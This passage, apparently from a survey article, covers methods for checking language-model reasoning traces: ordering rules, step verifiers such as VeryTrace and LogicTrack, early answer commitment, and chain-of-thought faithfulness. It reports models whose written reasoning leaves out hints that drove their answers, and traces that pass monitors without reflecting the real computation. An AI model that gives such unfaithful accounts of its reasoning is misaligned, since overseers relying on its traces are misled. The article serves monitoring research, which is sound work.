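The rule may also reject answers that the tool results do support. A language model judging the same traces found support for 6.4% of the answers, while the rule passed 20.9%. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient for support. But the judge and the rule agreed on only 77.6% of traces, which implies that the rule failed about 60% of the answers the judge accepted. One possible reason is that an agent can piece together a full file path from several directory listings, none of which contains all of it.

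### Are the steps valid?

A well-ordered trace can reach the right answer through invalid steps. In *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models puzzles about events in time. Each puzzle states some facts, such as "A overlaps B", and asks a yes-or-no question about another pair of events. The model lists its steps as claims about pairs, and a solver works out which relations the facts allow for each pair. Mid-sized models gave the right answer with at least one invalid step at a rate of about 28%. Some smaller models gave the wrong answer after valid steps.

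The 28% probably overstates how often the logic was bad. A step counts as valid only if it names exactly the relations that remain possible, so a true but imprecise claim fails. Yes-or-no questions also make it easy to be right by luck.

The solver could check these steps because the models wrote them in a fixed format. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) extends step checking to ordinary prose. One language model lists the problem's facts and constraints without seeing the reasoning, so it can't leave out a constraint to make the reasoning look valid. Another model then translates the reasoning into steps, each of which is a computation, an assumption, a deduction or a conclusion. Every step has to list the earlier claims it relies on.

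Ordinary software recomputes the calculations and tests any constraints that the translation states as formulas. For a deduction, a language model checks only whether the claim follows from its premises. If any test fails, the original model receives the error and revises its reasoning, up to five times.

In the earlier example of a gate on prose, the model passed the gate by confirming that 3 packs cost 9 dollars. VeryTrace would catch the mistake if it had recorded the constraint 12 × packs ≥ 40, because 3 packs hold only 36 pens.

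One of VeryTrace's tests is itself an ordering rule. A step may rely only on claims that earlier steps have established:

∀x G(uses(x) → Y O claims(x))

Here x ranges over all claims except those given in the problem.

Zhong and colleagues measured how VeryTrace affected final answers. With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 90.0% on the 2025 AIME, or two more problems out of 30, and from 60.3% to 89.3% on 300 robot planning tasks. On questions about family relationships, VeryTrace did no better than a simpler method in which the model writes questions to check its own draft (70.0% against 70.3%). Only 3% of the computing steps in those questions were suitable for checking by software, compared with 81% on the AIME. Llama-3.3-70B improved from 3.3% to 26.7% on the AIME, but the much stronger Qwen model checked its work, so some of that gain may come from the Qwen model's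 mathematical ability.

Better answers don't prove that the accepted steps are valid. On a separate set of school mathematics solutions, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the faulty ones and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. At those rates, if half the traces were faulty, about one in ten accepted traces would contain an error.

### Checking each step with a solver

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests each step before the model writes the next one, to stop mistakes from spreading. The model writes its premises, any background knowledge and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates them into logic, and the solver Z3 tests whether the premises could all be true while the conclusion is false. If they could, the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, a model can't validly conclude that Mia has enough pens from "a pack holds 12 pens", "Mia needs 40" and "she buys 3 packs".

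LogicTrack also tests whether the premises come from the problem and are consistent with each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. It returns a step with a low score to the model with an explanation of the failure. If the retries also fail, LogicTrack keeps the candidate with the highest score, so a finished trace can contain steps that never passed.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of logic and reasoning questions. Four of them are shown here:

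| Model | Right answers, without → with LogicTrack | Right answers with every step verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.7% → 78.5% | 21.5% → 46.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.5% → 70.4% | 26.1% → 39.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 81.0% → 81.1% | 19.4% → 27.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% → 56.8% | 9.2% → 32.8% |

Even with LogicTrack, about a third of GPT-4o-mini's traces reached the right answer with at least one unverified step. An unverified step isn't necessarily wrong, because the translation may have failed or the solver may have been unable to decide. The gains in the last column also overstate the method's benefit, because it retries steps until they pass the same kind of test that produces the score.

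Hu and colleagues also trained models on traces in which a wrong step is followed by its correction. Llama-3.1-8B then got 68.1% of answers right without a solver, up from 55.1%, but its share of unverified steps also rose, from 41.7% to about 44.5%.

### Combining step checks with ordering rules

Step checks and ordering rules catch different faults. A trace that goes setup, derive, answer can be perfectly logical and still skip a required check. To test for both kinds of fault, the labelling function can add the label "valid" to every step that passes a step checker. A rule can then require a valid check before the answer:

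(¬answer) W (check ∧ valid)

Requiring every step to be valid would be too strict for models that correct themselves. Mia's original trace contains an invalid derivation at step 2, but the model finds and fixes it. A fairer rule would be G((derive ∧ ¬valid) → F revise), which requires a revision after every invalid derivation. Mia's trace satisfies it because of the revision at step 4.

VeryTrace's lists of premises show which earlier claim a check relies on, so a monitor could use them to distinguish a check of the old 9 dollars from a check of the new 12, which plain labels can't do. Rules that use these lists can still give wrong results if the step checker makes a mistake, just as other rules can if the labeller does.

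### Do extra checks help?

*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models need repeated checks by stopping them on date arithmetic problems after a set number of consecutive checks of the same answer. The test bears on whether a rule should require several checks or only one.

| Model | Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
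| Qwen3-235B | none | 52.9% | 2,722 |
| Qwen3-235B | after two checks | 62.2% | 1,315 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 83.8% | 4,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | after two checks | 68.9% | 1,874 |
| Qwen3-32B | after three checks | 80.2% | 2,463 |

Qwen3-235B tended to find the right answer early and then abandon it while exploring alternatives, so stopping sooner helped. Qwen3-32B usually reached the right answer late, and stopping it after two checks cut off useful work.

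The drop for Qwen3-32B doesn't show that its third check found the errors, because stopping a run removes everything that would have come later, including new derivations. But the results are a good reason not to reward a model for the number of checks it writes.

### Did the model work in the order it wrote?

A model's answer may be fixed before it writes the steps that seem to lead there. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, looked for this by forcing the model to answer before any reasoning, and again with the reasoning cut off after each sentence. The list of answers for each trace shows whether and when the answer changed.

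For the small model Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of cases, apparently not counting changes that lasted just a few sentences. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. The average hides large differences between tasks. This table includes the brief changes:

| Task | Traces in which the answer changed | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|
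| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 80.6% | 42.6% |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 64.7% |
| Multiple choice | 41.4% | 35.7% |
| Choosing a tool | 2.3% | 41.3% |

When choosing a tool, the model nearly always picked the one it would have picked without any reasoning. These traces would satisfy a rule that the model must explain its choice before calling the tool, even though the explanation hardly ever affected the choice.

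An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a step was useless, because a genuine check that finds no mistake should leave the answer as it was. An answer forced by interrupting the model may also be a guess it would not have kept.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also measured the probability of the answer after each step. Reasoning models from several families typically switched from changing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left the probability unchanged. Stopping at the switch shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on accuracy.

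Written reasoning can omit what drives an answer. The strongest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and compare the model's answer with the one it gives without the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. If a hint of "9 dollars" leads a model to write a setup, a derivation, a check and then the answer 9 dollars, the trace passes the ordering rules without mentioning the hint.

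*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* also describes models that make a mistake in a written step and still reach the right answer without writing a correction. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have done some of the computation outside them.

### When a model needs its written steps

Despite these results, written reasoning does contribute to accuracy. When Datta and colleagues removed all of it, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points on the numeric questions, compared with 15 on multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-235B's date arithmetic, where long reasoning raised accuracy from 95.9% to 99.4% on the easiest questions and from 8.7% to 45.4% on the hardest.

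Written order also seems to follow internal order more closely on hard problems. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared what a monitor could learn from the text with what a probe could learn from the network's internal activity. On the easier questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the probe could often read the final answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started much lower and improved gradually as the reasoning went on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites another study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, although that study tested only one kind of hint.

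A model could need the text of its reasoning without following the argument in it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also mentions a proposal to treat written reasoning as working memory stored outside the network, rather than as an explanation for a reader. On this view, a model could depend on a sentence for some reason other than its apparent meaning.

A more direct test is to change a step and let the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into written reasoning and examines whether the continuation follows them. To test an ordering rule, one would change the check. In Mia's trace, one could replace "3 packs hold only 36 pens, which is too few" with "3 packs hold 36 pens, which is enough". If the model then answers 9 dollars, the check affected the answer. If it still answers 12 dollars, it either ignored the check or noticed the inserted mistake, so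 one needs to test many problems and examine how the model reached each answer.

### When written order is enough

For many uses, the requirement is only that events happen in a certain order, so checking it doesn't require knowing what happened inside the network. A bank that requires approval before a payment can use a reliable log of tool calls to check whether the approval came first. An auditor can use the same kind of log to establish whether a clinical assistant opened the patient's record before recommending a drug.

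Tool calls also limit what could have influenced a decision, since an agent can't use a result it hasn't retrieved. Reasoning in prose doesn't have this limit, because the model may already have everything it needs in the prompt or in its memory, and could settle on an answer before writing the first step.

We learn more from a violation than from a pass, because a check that comes too late can't have shaped the answer, while a model may ignore a check that comes in time.

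Using a trace to find out why a model gave an answer requires more care. For example, a reader may want to know whether the model weighed the evidence before rejecting a loan application. The written order is only a proxy for the internal computation, so a pass is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer unless experiments on the same model and similar problems show that changing the written steps changes the answer. Training a model to satisfy a rule about its trace can make the trace even weaker evidence.
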